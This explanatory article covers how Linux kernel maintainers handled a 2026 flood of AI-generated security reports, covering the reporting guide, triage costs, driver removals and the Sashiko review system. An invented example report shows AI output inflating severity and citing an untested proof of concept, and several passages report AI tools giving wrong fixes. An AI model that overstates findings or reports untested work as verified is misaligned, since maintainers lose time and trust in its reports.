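Each bug gets its own email, because different maintainers will work on different bugs at different times. Two bugs can share an email only if they are closely related and the same maintainers are likely to fix both in a single patch.

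Last, the reporter decides whether to copy the security team. Pogorelec says reporters should do so on their first report, on a report they were asked to revise, and whenever two or fewer maintainers will receive the message. In his first draft of that last rule, Tarreau mentioned spam filters and vacations, either of which could leave a private report unread. Reporters can also copy the team when they need help judging a bug's impact, and can write to it alone if they cannot identify a maintainer. They should never copy it on a message to a public list. If the webcam driver has one maintainer, Novak therefore copies the team on her report but not on her patch.

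### Five faults in AI-written reports

The guide's section on AI tools, which Tarreau wrote, covers five common faults.

| Fault | Why it causes trouble | What the reporter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive length | Triagers have to search several pages for the affected files, versions and impact | Put a clear summary and the critical details first |
| Formatting | Markdown tags clutter the text and break when people quote it in replies | Convert the report to plain text |
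| Speculation about impact | Theoretical consequences add noise and complicate triage | Give only facts that others can verify |
| Untested reproducer | If it doesn't work, there may be no bug | Test it thoroughly before writing |
| No fix | Many tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it | Ask the tool for a fix and test that too |

Markdown marks up text with symbols, such as double asterisks for bold, which chatbot websites turn into formatting. Email programs usually show the symbols instead. When Tarreau proposed discouraging Markdown in November 2025, the kernel developer Kees Cook objected that it was easy for people to read and that the kernel's own documentation used a similar format. He preferred to warn people against PDF and ZIP files.

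Tarreau asked whether Cook had tried to read the latest reports, which were full of asterisks and had no spacing or indentation. Readers were tempted to paste them into an online viewer, which would have given a confidential report to an outside website. Tarreau said reports in this style were AI-generated "close to 100% of the time" and he could not remember one that was valid and ready to act on. He hoped having to remove the formatting would make people read what their tools had written.

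Cook was right that a short report with a few asterisks is readable. Tarreau's best evidence also went out of date within months, once most of the reports were correct. The plain-text rule doesn't force anyone to read the report either, since an AI tool can produce plain text on request. Readability and confidentiality are still enough to justify the rule, because following it takes the reporter so little effort.

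### The same bug in two reports

Here is an invented example of an AI-written report on the webcam bug, describing the version of the bug that any user can trigger. A real report in this style could run to several pages.

```
Subject: CRITICAL: Full Kernel Compromise in Linux Webcam Stack

# Executive Summary
Our **advanced security assessment** uncovered a **critical**
memory corruption vulnerability in the **latest mainline** kernel.

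## Impact Analysis (Estimated Severity: **9.8**)
A sophisticated attacker could potentially:
- **Seize full control** of the kernel
- **Steal** passwords and encryption keys
- **Move laterally** across the corporate network
- **Disrupt** hospitals and other critical infrastructure

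## Technical Details
`examplecam_set_name()` **may not** adequately validate its input.

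## Proof of Concept
See the attached `poc.zip` (not yet tested on real hardware).

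## Recommendation
Implement **robust input validation** throughout the driver.
```

Under the current rules, Novak would send something closer to this:

```
To: the examplecam maintainer
Cc: security@kernel.org
Subject: examplecam: any user can overflow the camera name buffer

examplecam_set_name() copies a camera name into a 32-byte buffer
without checking its length. A 40-byte name overwrites the next
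8 bytes of kernel memory. Any local user can crash the machine.

Affected versions: 6.12 to 7.4-rc5 (tested on 7.4-rc5)
Conditions: examplecam driver loaded, camera plugged in,
default permissions on the device file
Reproducer: setname.c, below. Run as an ordinary user, it crashed
the machine 10 times out of 10. With the patch, it gets an error.
Patch: on the public media list today, under the title
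"examplecam: check the length of the camera name"

I found this with an AI tool and ran the tests myself.

[crash trace]
[source code of setname.c, ten lines]
```

The first subject line could describe hundreds of bugs. The second names the driver and the fault, so a triager can forward the message or recognize a duplicate almost without opening it. The exact versions let the maintainer check whether a recent fix already covers them.

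Novak dropped the severity score and the list of disastrous consequences because nobody had demonstrated any of those consequences. She reports that an ordinary user can crash the machine because she saw it happen. If her program had also given the user root, she would add a sentence saying so. The conditions help the maintainer judge how many people the bug affects, and "default permissions" shows that it isn't limited to administrators.

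The reproducer is now in the email instead of an archive, so the maintainer can read all ten lines before running them. The reporter also includes test results showing that her patch works, whereas the first report recommended "robust input validation" and left the maintainer to write the fix. The maintainer can match the two messages by the title of the public patch, and the mention of an AI tool explains why the reporter has already posted the fix.

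Novak couldn't have produced the second report by asking an AI tool to shorten the first, because the first contains no version range, conditions or test results, and someone had to find these out.

### Instructions for AI assistants

The Linux kernel documentation also has instructions for the AI tools themselves. Its *AI Coding Assistants* requires an assistant to write a fix for any bug it finds, because an assistant that can find a bug can nearly always fix it. The fix is likely to be better if the assistant writes it in the same session, while it still has its analysis to work from. The assistant must then build the kernel without new warnings, test the fix, and run checkpatch.pl, a script that looks for common mistakes in patches.

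The assistant must read all of the process documentation before starting these steps, and the Linux kernel documentation rules out relying on passages found by keyword search. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must also try to write a reproducer, and it must stop if the finding looks wrong. This is probably the most useful instruction for the security list, because it can prevent a false report before a person has spent time on it.

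The rule on testing the fix is weaker, because the Linux kernel documentation allows an assistant to repeat its complete analysis of the code instead of running the reproducer again. If the first analysis misread the code, the second may well make the same mistake, and a fix for a bug that doesn't exist could then pass the test.

The security guide also says the assistant must prepare a plain-text report with the four required items. The report must start with a temporary section that lists who should receive the patch and who should receive the report, and reminds the reporter to check their email program's settings. The reporter must delete this section before sending the report. If it is still there when the report arrives, the maintainer can be fairly sure that nobody read the report before sending it.

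All of this depends on the assistant having the instructions. A person who knows the rules can tell it to read them, and an assistant working in a copy of the kernel source, which includes the documentation, may come across them. But someone who pastes a single driver into a chatbot may get a report from a model that doesn't have the rules.

### How the guide changed

In August 2025, well before the flood of 2026, Tarreau moved the security team's email address two paragraphs down in the guide so that people would be more likely to see the requirements before they found out where to write. When Kroah-Hartman approved the plain-text patch that December, he remarked that "it's obvious not many people seem to read this file". Tarreau answered that it at least gave the team a place to point people to.

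On 3 April 2026, nine days before the release of Linux 7.0, Tarreau sent three more patches to address difficulties the team had faced that week. In them he listed the required contents of a report, explained how to use get_maintainer.pl, and asked reporters for a working email address. He hoped the team would no longer have to explain how to find the maintainers "for 90% of reports", and he wanted the page updated quickly so that the team could refer people who sent incomplete reports to it. Kroah-Hartman accepted the patches within five hours. The 7.0 documentation therefore included the four required items, but it had no section on AI tools, and its instructions were still to copy the security team on every report.

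Of the three patches that Torvalds merged in May, one added the section on AI tools, another added the definition of a security bug and the threat model, and the third asked reporters to copy the security team less often. Tarreau's draft of 26 April had asked reporters not to copy the team when writing to three or more maintainers unless they needed specific help. After Kroah-Hartman commented, Tarreau made an exception for people sending their first few reports. He expected this to reduce mail from prolific reporters without losing messages from newcomers.

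The change in who is copied on reports makes it harder to tell whether the flood has eased. When an experienced reporter writes only to a large group of maintainers, they still have to deal with the bug, but the message never reaches the security list. Traffic on the list could therefore fall even if maintainers received as many reports as before.

Tarreau planned to keep making "small incremental improvements" and observe the effects. Over the following months, developers added the instructions for AI assistants and the rule against accepting "latest mainline" or a distribution's version number. By November, these edits had left some topics organized differently across the guide. Rudra reports that the largest of the 14 patches merged for 7.4-rc5 only put paragraphs in a better order, and that the other 13 each changed a single paragraph.

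The guide had also become much longer. The April and May patches added 472 lines in about six weeks, 132 in April and 340 in May. The threat model accounted for 236 of the May lines. That is a lot to read for people who, by Kroah-Hartman's account, were not reading the shorter version. Length matters less for an AI assistant, which can read the whole guide in seconds.

### What reporters have had to do since November

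A newcomer must now send one report and wait until somebody confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. People who ignore this rule may get no reply. If someone's AI tool has found 20 bugs and leaves the version out of every report, this lets the team explain the mistake once instead of 20 times. The rule also fits what Tarreau said in 2025, that most people who wrote again tried to improve after getting feedback.

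Under this rule, if nobody answers the first report for ten days, the newcomer has to wait ten days to report the other 19 bugs, and some of them may be more serious than the first. Other people may well have reported the easy ones by then. That suits the maintainers, but it gives a newcomer who wants credit for the discoveries a reason to break the rule.

After sending a report, the reporter has seven days to answer questions from the security team or the maintainers, who will most likely drop the report if the answers take longer. The older text warned that developers might abandon a report if the sender did not respond promptly, but it set no deadline. Someone who understands the bug should be able to answer in time easily, while a person who has only forwarded a tool's output may have to ask the tool each question and hope that the answer is right.

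Maintainers have no matching deadline. A reporter who hears nothing for a week can resend the report in plain text and without attachments, copying the security team and noting that it is a second attempt. Resending helps if the first message was lost, and the note should keep triagers from mistaking the second for a new report.

The November text also prohibits archives, binary files and PDFs, much as Cook had suggested a year earlier. Reporters can attach a reproducer that is too long for the email, but only as plain-text source code. They must now replace bulky items such as filesystem images, which the earlier guide accepted, with scripts that generate them. A maintainer can read a script to see which values in the image are wrong, whereas the image itself could be hundreds of megabytes.

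Tarreau moved the security address down the page in 2025, and it has since been removed from the networking documentation and the guide to submitting patches. Both changes make it harder to find the address without seeing the rules. They don't affect people who already have the address, or whose AI tool learned it from an older copy of the documentation.

### Ignoring reports that break the rules

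The kernel project has little power to enforce any of this. It doesn't employ the reporters and usually has no contract with them, so its main penalty is to ignore a report. This works best for obvious faults, such as a missing version or a ZIP file. A maintainer may need an hour to discover that a reproducer doesn't work, and by then ignoring the report saves little time.

Ignoring a badly written report also leaves the bug unfixed if the report was right. This is less likely when several people report the same bug. If maintainers ignored half of all reports at random, the chance of ignoring all five reports of one bug would be about 3%, compared with 50% for a bug reported only once. Ignoring badly written reports is therefore fairly safe for bugs that AI tools find easily and riskier for unusual ones. Nobody outside the team can tell how often it has left a real vulnerability unfixed,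 because the reports and the decisions to ignore them are private.

Senders learn nothing if they get no reply. If most people improve after feedback, a one-line reply with a link to the guide is probably worth sending the first time. After that, it is easier to justify ignoring someone who keeps making the same mistakes.

The rules are hardest on honest people with little experience. Someone whose laptop freezes whenever a certain program runs may have found a serious bug, but probably uses a distribution's kernel and has never built one from source. The rules require this person to install an official version, reproduce the freeze, work out which versions have the bug, and set up an email program that doesn't mangle plain text. If a bug appears only once a week, the person may never find a reliable way to reproduce it. The person could report it to the distribution instead, whose developers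 know what is in their own kernel.

The guide lets people who can't locate a bug in the code ask the security team for help, and copying the team on a first report gives newcomers someone to correct their mistakes. An AI tool can also help an inexperienced person find the maintainers, write the patch and remove the formatting. But the person may still not understand the result well enough to discuss it, which the guide requires of every reporter.

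Tarreau wrote in his May patch that reports are typically good enough when the sender has verified both the bug and the fix. That is one maintainer's impression, but it supports putting most of the effort into testing. Formatting matters less, because a maintainer can read past a few stray asterisks but loses time investigating a bug that doesn't exist.

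## Sorting the reports that arrive

When Novak's report on the webcam driver arrives, a triager on the security team reads it to find out which code it concerns and what an attacker could do. The triager then searches the private list's messages, the public archives and the driver's recent changes for an earlier report or a fix. If there is none, the triager checks the claim by reading the code and, with the right hardware, running the reproducer. A careful reporter can do much of this in advance. In 2025, Kroah-Hartman mentioned a real security bug found with an AI tool. The people who found it had verified it and written a patch before contacting the team.

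Next, the triager makes sure the right maintainer has the report, and one of the two asks the reporter for anything missing. A public exchange from June 2026 shows how much a straight answer helps. Alhouseen (2026), in *[PATCH] staging* proposed a change to vme_user, a driver for an old type of industrial computer. Dan Carpenter, a kernel developer, pointed out that the patch mixed two bug fixes. Alhouseen replied the same day that he didn't have the hardware and had only run two checks on the text of the patch, and he asked the developers to drop it. He did not say whether he had used an AI tool.

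Torvalds complained in May about people who send a report and then disappear. If the reporter doesn't reply, the maintainer has to work out the missing details or drop a report that may be correct. Otherwise, the last step is to agree on a fix, which can take several rounds of comments and tests.

A correct duplicate can get through most of these steps. Suppose a second person reports the webcam bug as "heap corruption through a device control call". The triager searches for those words and misses the fix, which mentions only a length check. Running the reproducer on the version named in the report doesn't reveal the duplicate, because that version still has the bug and crashes. The report then goes to the maintainer, who fixed the bug two weeks ago and recognizes it immediately.

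### An illustration of the daily load

Nobody has published how long these steps take. The minutes in this table are assumptions, and they cover everyone's time, including the maintainer's.

| Step | Duplicate found by the search | Duplicate missed by the search | False report | New bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Look for an earlier report or fix | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
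| Check the claim | – | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Find the maintainer | – | 5 | – | 5 |
| Question the reporter | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Agree on a fix | – | – | – | 60 |
| Explain and close | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| **Total minutes** | **20** | **70** | **65** | **125** |

Suppose ten reports arrive in a day, of which three are duplicates, two are false and five describe new bugs. They take 13.6 hours if the search finds all three duplicates and 16.1 hours if it finds none. Five reports in the same proportions take 6.8 to 8 hours, about one person's working day.

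New bugs take most of the time in this example. Duplicates make up 30% of the reports but 7% of the work when the search finds them, and 22% when it doesn't. They are a larger share of the security team's work, because the maintainers do most of the work on fixes. Excluding fixes, missed duplicates take nearly a third of the time. These results depend on the assumed mix of reports, and a higher share of duplicates would fit Torvalds's description better.

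Maintainers spend more time on reports when their questions go unanswered. If the reporters of two new bugs stop replying, and a maintainer spends an hour on each bug working out what its reporter could have explained in 15 minutes, that adds an hour and a half to the day's work.

### How often the tools are wrong

Kroah-Hartman ran the best-known test of accuracy, an informal one. In a March interview with *The Register*, quoted by PC Gamer, he said he gave an AI tool "a really stupid prompt" and got back 60 problems with a fix for each. He judged about 40 of the fixes correct and about 20 wrong, though he thought even the wrong ones had "a relatively real problem" behind them. His test therefore mainly measures how often the fixes were wrong.

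By the summer, Kroah-Hartman was writing in his slides that the "best" models are "still wrong ¼ the time", with a link to a message he had posted on 14 July. On 3 August, in a passage quoted under his post about the new rules for staging drivers, he said that at least a third of the results from even the best tools were "flat out wrong or harmful".

These figures don't show that the models improved and then got worse. He was probably counting different things, since a patch can be harmful even when the bug is real, and a sample of 60 is too small to distinguish a rate of a quarter from a third. All three figures measure the tools' output, but the list receives only what people choose to send. Someone who tests every finding will send few false reports even if the tool is often wrong.

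The August rules put the burden of proof on the sender. Kroah-Hartman no longer accepts AI-assisted patches to staging drivers, except for security fixes that the sender has proved on the actual hardware. One person asked what would stop people from submitting such patches until he missed one. Kroah-Hartman replied that it was "very obvious" when a newcomer was using a language model. It may be less obvious with more experienced people.

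### More people and more money

The security team has already brought in more maintainers to share the work on the list, but they have little spare time. In the illustration, agreeing on fixes takes five of the 13.6 hours, and extra triagers do little to reduce that. Reviewers can also leave. One withdrew from memory management over AI-generated patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

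The full-time developer listed in Kroah-Hartman's slides would make more difference. Under these assumptions, everything except the fixes takes 4.3 hours a day at five reports and 8.6 at ten, so one person could almost keep up. But that person would need to know much of the kernel, and reports would pile up during vacations. It also matters who pays the salary, because members aren't allowed to tell their employers what the list is discussing, and a company that paid someone only to read it would have an interest in knowing.

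A larger sum came from the AI industry. On 17 March the Linux Foundation (2026), the nonprofit that employs Kroah-Hartman, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's security programs, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. AWS said the grants were meant to help projects deal with the surge in AI-generated vulnerability reports. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* emphasizes making AI security tools part of maintainers' ordinary work.

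The grants are for open-source software in general. If an experienced developer costs $250,000 a year, $12.5 million pays for 50 developers for one year, and the kernel alone has more than 5,000. Fifty good triagers spread over the most important projects would still be a great help. Spending the money on tools could reach more projects, but someone has to check what the tools produce. Several of the donors also sell the models used to find bugs, so it seems fair for them to pay for some of the resulting work.

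Money can also attract reports. The data transfer program curl stopped paying bug bounties, which are cash rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. Its maintainers had been among those complaining about "AI slop", as Privacy Guides' *Linux Removes Support for Legacy AppleTalk Protocol in Response to AI Patches* (2026) notes. Without a reward, people have less reason to send a report they haven't checked. But correct reports take time to handle too, and curl was getting many of those by March, according to a participant in hanno's thread.

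The kernel project can't copy this remedy because it pays no bounties of its own. In a project as small as curl, a few people can know nearly all the code, so they rarely have to look for the right maintainer and are more likely to remember an earlier report. But they have fewer people to call on when too many reports arrive.

### Checking reports with a second AI tool

Companies that sell AI models also suggest using them on incoming reports. Jeff (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to have models judge whether reports are correct and how severe they are, find duplicates, and draft reproducers and patches. He sarcastically asked "What could go wrong?" about leaving both the finding and the fixing to AI.

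Suppose that 100 reports arrive, 25 of them false, and that a second tool misjudges a quarter of the reports it checks. It accepts about 56 of the 75 correct reports and 6 of the 25 false ones. Of the accepted reports, 90% are correct, compared with 75% of all the reports. But the tool also rejects about 19 correct reports along with 19 false ones, so half of the rejected reports describe real bugs. With this error rate, the tool could help the team decide what to read first, but the team could not safely throw away the reports it rejects.

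The calculation assumes that the two tools make mistakes independently. If both use the same model, the second may accept the same bad argument as the first, so different models are a better check. One of the networking subsystem's maintainers, Kicinski (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Networking deletions for 7.1*, found that Gemini easily caught errors in the way drivers give devices direct access to memory, while the other models he had tried caught none of them.

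By August the networking developers were running several leading models on every patch, with a budget and access that Meta had helped them get. Kicinski wrote that this "eliminates some hallucinations", although the developers were still "completely overwhelmed". A commenter on the quotation compared this to a protection racket, with AI companies selling the fix for a problem they had created. The comparison is unfair to the developers, who need help whoever caused the problem, but it is a reason not to depend on one company's free access.

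Private reports are harder to check this way than public patches. In his slides, Kroah-Hartman advises people to run models on their own machines and never to upload anything that isn't public. A security team that followed his advice could not paste a report of an unfixed vulnerability into a company's chatbot, and a model it ran itself might be less accurate.

Finding duplicates is probably the best use for a second tool. If it flags a new report as a possible match for last week's webcam fix, a person can compare the two in about a minute, and a wrong match does little harm. In April, Gushchin (2026), who works on Sashiko, was planning a database for bugs that the system finds in existing code. It would merge duplicates and sort the bugs by source file, but he worried that many of them would "remain there forever".

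### Deleting the code

Developers can also delete the code that the reports are about. In April 2026, LWN's *Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports* described several efforts to do this, mostly in networking, "as an alternative to dealing with" the increase in reports.

Kicinski sent Torvalds the main batch on 23 April, and Torvalds merged it for Linux 7.1 the next day. Privacy Guides puts the total at 138,161 lines, or about a third of one percent of the kernel. The list in the merge message from Torvalds includes:

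- the ISDN subsystem, along with a Bluetooth feature that relied on it;
- AX.25 and two related protocols, NET/ROM and ROSE, which amateur radio operators use to exchange data, along with the drivers for their equipment;
- unused protocols and old drivers for ATM, a networking technology once common among telephone companies;
- CAIF, a protocol for communicating with modems;
- 14 drivers for old Ethernet cards.

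Kicinski argued that this code had to "find a dedicated owner or get deleted" if the developers were to have "a fighting chance of surviving the LLM-pocalypse". He wrote that it had been a burden for years because syzbot kept finding bugs in it and inexperienced people kept trying to fix them. Whenever the developers discussed removing it, someone objected, but he could never tell how many of the objectors used it and how many were just nostalgic. NFC, the short-range wireless technology used for contactless payments, was on the same list of burdens but survived because someone offered to help.

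Privacy Guides quotes another sentence from the request, which Torvalds left out of the merge message. In it, Kicinski passed on an estimate from Paolo Abeni, another networking maintainer, that they spent about 40% of their time checking the output of language models. The figure covers both patches and bug reports across the whole networking subsystem, so deleting the old code could recover only part of that time.

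Daniel Palmer objected that users of the old Ethernet cards had not had enough time to come forward. Kicinski replied that real users "show up a few releases later", so waiting for more answers on the mailing list had little value. He said they normally send an email and the developers restore the driver. Torvalds agreed that restoring a driver would be easy and doubted that anyone still used one of the cards, the 3c509, "except in museum setups". Lunn (2026), who wrote the patches for 12 of the drivers, hoped that anyone restoring one would also volunteer to maintain it. He guessed that the remaining users were enthusiasts who could judge for themselves which AI-reported bugs were worth fixing.

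The 3c509 driver was back within a month. On 21 May, in Torvalds (2026), *[GIT PULL] Networking for v7.1-rc5*, Torvalds responded to a request to restore it, which was made because a developer named Maciej wanted to maintain it. He admitted he was "not unhappy", since it was the card he remembered most fondly. The driver returned before the final release of 7.1, so people who use only finished versions would hardly have noticed. But a commenter replying to kernellogger worried that people who rely on old drivers and don't follow the kernel mailing list might learn of a removal a year or more later.

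Amateur radio operators lost more when the kernel dropped their protocols, which Kicinski had proposed removing only on 21 April, three days before the merge. Høiland-Jørgensen (2026), in *[PATCH net-deletions] net*, approved the patch, in which Kicinski wrote that nobody had helped with the "influx of the AI-generated bug reports" and that the code had to be removed "to protect our sanity". Kicinski moved the code to a separate repository and offered to take it back if someone cleaned it up.

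Amateur radio operators disagreed about how much they needed the kernel code. In September 2025, Ranch (2025), in *[ROSE] [AX25] 6.15.10 long term stable kernel oops*, described a very active community and said the kernel's version had features no other software offered. Pidoux (2025), the founding president of AMSAT-France, added that many small university satellites used AX.25. But when Hemminger (2026) asked in April whether the protocols could run outside the kernel, Dan Cross answered that the amateur radio mailing list was already moving toward that. The radio links are slow, so they don't need the speed of kernel code, and popular programs already handle AX.25 and NET/ROM. ROSE was the main protocol they didn't handle. ICQ Podcast's *Linux Kernel Drops AX.25 and Amateur Radio Subsystem Support*, made for radio amateurs, also described the news as less serious than it sounded.

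On 12 May, Pidoux offered five fixes for ROSE that he had tested on real hardware, and asked for them to be added to the stable kernels that still contained it. Kicinski asked whether Pidoux could target the separate repository, and said he thought he had compiled its code but had not tested it. Three days later, Kicinski told him to submit the fixes through GitHub. The usual route into the stable kernels was difficult because a fix normally has to be in the mainline first, and the mainline no longer had the code. Deleting code therefore doesn't protect people who run older kernels, and anyone scanning those kernels can still report its bugs.

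More removals followed. In June, after a burst of AI-generated fixes that nobody was reviewing, Kicinski proposed deleting AppleTalk, a protocol Apple had dropped in 2009. On 3 August Kroah-Hartman sent a patch to delete a driver for Moxa serial cards, and on 27 November he asked Torvalds to merge the removal of vme_user.

*GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the vme_user patch removed 8,931 lines, including the kernel's remaining support for VME, a standard for connecting the boards in industrial computers. The patch reached the mailing list on 21 October, and Kroah-Hartman accepted it that day. Torvalds merged it on 27 November, and it was released in 7.4-rc5 two days later. Kroah-Hartman said that nobody used the driver and that language models kept trying to find security bugs in it. The threat model already excluded staging drivers, but that rule had not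 kept people from spending time on this one.

### Whether AI reports caused the removals

The Moxa driver is the clearest example of code that was already neglected. It's FOSS's *Nobody Touched This Linux Driver for Years, Until AI Started Poking Around* (2026) reports that the company discontinued the cards in 2017 and told a kernel developer in 2021 that it had no plans to continue the product line. In May 2026 a Moxa employee offered to help write the removal patch. Kroah-Hartman acted in August, when language models were starting to find "interesting" things in the code. The reports affected the timing of the driver's removal, which would surely have happened eventually.

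The amateur radio code is a similar case, though it had more users. In September 2025, months before the surge in good reports, a networking developer was already saying that AX.25 had been "quite broken" for a long time and would have to go at some point. The code's defenders had won earlier arguments over removing it, but the work of handling AI reports seems to have settled the matter in favor of removal.

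The history of vme_user gives more support to the view that AI reports were the cause. The VME code had been shrinking for years, and by 2022 Bergmann had removed one of its two bridge drivers and its only remaining board. Yet in a 2024 message for Linux 6.12, Kroah-Hartman called vme_user the "one major bright spot" in staging, saying that people relied on it and that it was getting good development. In June 2026, Greg KH (2026), in *[PATCH] staging* answered an earlier proposal to delete it by asking, "Are you sure there are no current users?" By November he was sure that nobody used it. He may have learned more by then, but his published explanation contains no evidence about users, and Rudra notes that it doesn't show what the language models had found either.

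NFC and the 3c509 driver were old too, but both stayed because somebody agreed to look after them, which suggests that having a maintainer mattered more than age or bugs. Similarly, Torvalds kept a large batch of mostly AI-generated fixes to ext4, a widely used filesystem, in the release candidate that dropped vme_user, though he objected to the batch's size and timing. Code can go without a maintainer for years as long as few people report bugs in it. AI tools made unmaintained code much harder to keep, so the developers removed code that they might otherwise have left alone for another decade.

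## Reviewing the fix with Sashiko

Developers still have to fix the bugs in the code they keep, and someone has to review each fix. Under the reporting rules, anyone who finds a bug with an AI tool should also send a patch, which adds to the review work. If ten people find the missing length check in the webcam driver, its maintainer may have ten patches to compare. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, AI-written fixes have outnumbered bug reports, according to *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* in Tom's Hardware.

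A few reports can also lead to many patches. In November 2026, after a rise in AI-generated reports about the compressed filesystem SquashFS, its creator, Phillip Lougher, posted 23 patches. Only four of them fixed problems that AI tools had found, according to OpenNET's *Мэйнтейнер SquashFS оказался на грани ухода из-за AI-рецензирования патчей* (2026). Lougher had found the other bugs himself while checking and testing the code.

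Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects more than writing code has. They work for Google, which built a review tool, but reviewers have made the same complaint. According to Tom's Hardware, the reviewer who withdrew from memory management said the time wasted on AI slop was "already too much".

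Reviewers may also get less warning that an AI tool wrote a patch. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that maintainers decided in October to stop requiring the Assisted-by line. Torvalds has said that the basic issue should be trust in a patch, not AI, and that AI review can increase that trust.

He was talking about Sashiko, the AI system that reviews patches on the public mailing lists. It does not read the security list, sort reports or decide which bugs are security bugs. In the webcam example, Sashiko would review Novak's public patch but never receive her private report.

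### Origin and funding

Sashiko grew out of a set of prompts that Chris Mason, a kernel developer, wrote and published for anyone to use. The prompts are instructions for reviewing kernel code with a language model, and include general advice and notes on particular subsystems.

Roman Gushchin, a kernel engineer at Google, and his colleagues spent several months building a complete review system around them. Gushchin (2026) announced it on 17 March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, explaining that Sashiko divides a review into stages to make the model examine a change from different angles. The developers wrote most of Sashiko with Gemini CLI, Google's AI coding tool. They named it after a Japanese style of stitching that reinforces worn cloth.

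Google transferred ownership of the project to the Linux Foundation but still pays for all the computing and model use behind the public service, according to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*. Anyone can copy and change the code, but the public service runs on Gemini, which belongs to Google.

In March Sashiko covered the main kernel list and several others, and its reviews were available only on a website. By November it was completing about 1,200 reviews a day across more than 100 lists, according to *Google unveils Sashiko AI review tool for Linux kernel* (Mitchell, 2026). That is roughly five reviews for every change that developers accept, since many patches go through several versions and others are never accepted.

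### One patch, step by step

Suppose that Novak's first attempt at a fix contains a mistake. The lines marked with a plus sign are new:

```
 	mutex_lock(&cam->lock);
+	if (len > sizeof(cam->name))
+		return -EINVAL;
 	memcpy(cam->name, name, len);
 	mutex_unlock(&cam->lock);
```

The first line takes a lock so that two programs can't change the name at once, and the last line releases it. If the name is too long, the new code returns an error before reaching the last line. The lock stays taken, and the next program that tries to name the camera waits forever. Novak's reproducer sets one long name and exits, so her test passes.

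Sashiko collects the patch from the mailing list and applies it to a copy of the kernel source. It then gathers the surrounding code, including the functions the patch changes, the definitions of the data they use and the functions that call them directly. According to Mitchell, a planning stage next selects the specialist checks the patch needs and sets how much computing to use for each.

The project's documentation, the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, describes seven specialist stages in version 0.2.5. The last column below gives invented results for Novak's patch.

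| Stage | What the model looks for | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Design flaws; changes that break existing programs | No concern |
| Implementation | Differences between the description and the code | No concern |
| Execution flow | Logic errors; errors that the code doesn't handle | A 32-byte name leaves no room for the zero byte that ends a string |
| Resource management | Leaked memory; use of memory after the kernel has freed it | Unplugging the camera frees the name while a program may be reading it |
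| Locking | Deadlocks; conflicts between programs running at once | The new error path never releases the lock |
| Security | Overflows; leaks of private data | Printing a 32-byte name could reveal the memory next to it |
| Hardware | Incorrect access to a device's registers or memory | The planner skips this stage |

The specialist sessions run in parallel. Each produces a list of concerns and a list of possible problems it investigated and ruled out. Sashiko then merges duplicates. Here the execution-flow and security sessions have both found the missing zero byte, one describing the cause and the other the effect, so Novak should read about it only once.

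The next stage compares the concerns with the problems that other sessions ruled out. Suppose the security session raised a concern that a program could pass a negative length, but the execution-flow session ruled that out because the variable can't hold negative numbers. Sashiko should then drop the concern.

A further stage checks the remaining concerns against the code and rates their severity. Mitchell describes a newer arrangement, in which a lead verifier passes clear bugs on to the final report and sends doubtful ones to separate agents, which examine each place where the kernel calls the code in question. The final stage writes an email in the usual style of kernel reviewers, with comments below the relevant lines. For Novak's mistake, the comment might be "Does this return leave cam->lock held?"

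When Sashiko launched, it gave the model only a few tools, and letting the model run patches to test them was still an idea for later. A review done without running the patch can only predict what the code would do, so Novak should check the finding by setting a long name twice. If the second attempt hangs, the finding is correct.

Developers often split a large change into a series of patches, which complicates the review. The fourth patch may fix a fault in the second, and a tool that read only the second would report a problem that the finished code doesn't have. The fault may still matter, since kernel developers sometimes test the code as it stood partway through a series to find out which patch introduced a bug. Conference slides from Red Hat credit Sashiko with catching complicated locking problems that involve several patches, which it could not do by reading each patch alone.

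Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch "Sashiko" For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) includes the summary line of a real review. Sashiko reported one high-severity issue in the first patch of a series and no critical, medium or low ones. The review used 1,795,946 input tokens and 2,506 output tokens. The input total probably counts some of the same code many times, because an AI tool usually resends the earlier part of a session with each new request. Even so, examining the patch accounted for nearly all of the text.

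### Who receives the review

Sashiko publishes its reviews on its website along with the prompts, the model's reasoning and the problems it ruled out, so a maintainer who doubts a finding can look up how the model arrived at it. Sashiko emails reviews for a mailing list only if the list's maintainers have asked for them. By November, the maintainers of more than 70 lists had done so.

The list for KVM, which lets Linux run virtual machines, joined in May. Christopherson (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Email reviews from Sashiko enabled for kvm@*, explained that Sashiko would email a patch's author and copy the list, but not everyone else who had received the patch. Authors didn't have to answer the bot unless a maintainer said otherwise, though they would probably have to fix any real flaw it found.

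When Sashiko sends a review to fewer people, someone who hasn't seen it might report the same problem again. That would create on a public list the kind of duplication that Torvalds complained about on the private one. One developer had been answering Sashiko's reviews before noticing that most recipients of the patch couldn't see them. When this came up in a mailing-list exchange, another participant replied that Sashiko could write to everyone, but that this might cause friction because some people in the community are very vocal opponents of AI.

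### More context and more runs

A reviewer who reads only the changed lines can miss how they interact with the rest of the kernel. In the webcam patch, for example, a 32-byte name looks safe until someone reads the function that prints it. But giving the model more code costs more, and the model may find bugs unrelated to the patch.

bexelbie (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, measured how often this happens. The author, who works on Linux at Microsoft, used a script to sort 466 findings from 204 reviews on the memory-management list. About 72% concerned the patch itself, 12% concerned its interaction with existing code, and 9% were pre-existing bugs, meaning bugs that were there before the patch. The script could not classify the rest. It relied on phrases such as "not introduced by this patch", so the percentages are approximate, and they don't show whether the findings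 were correct.

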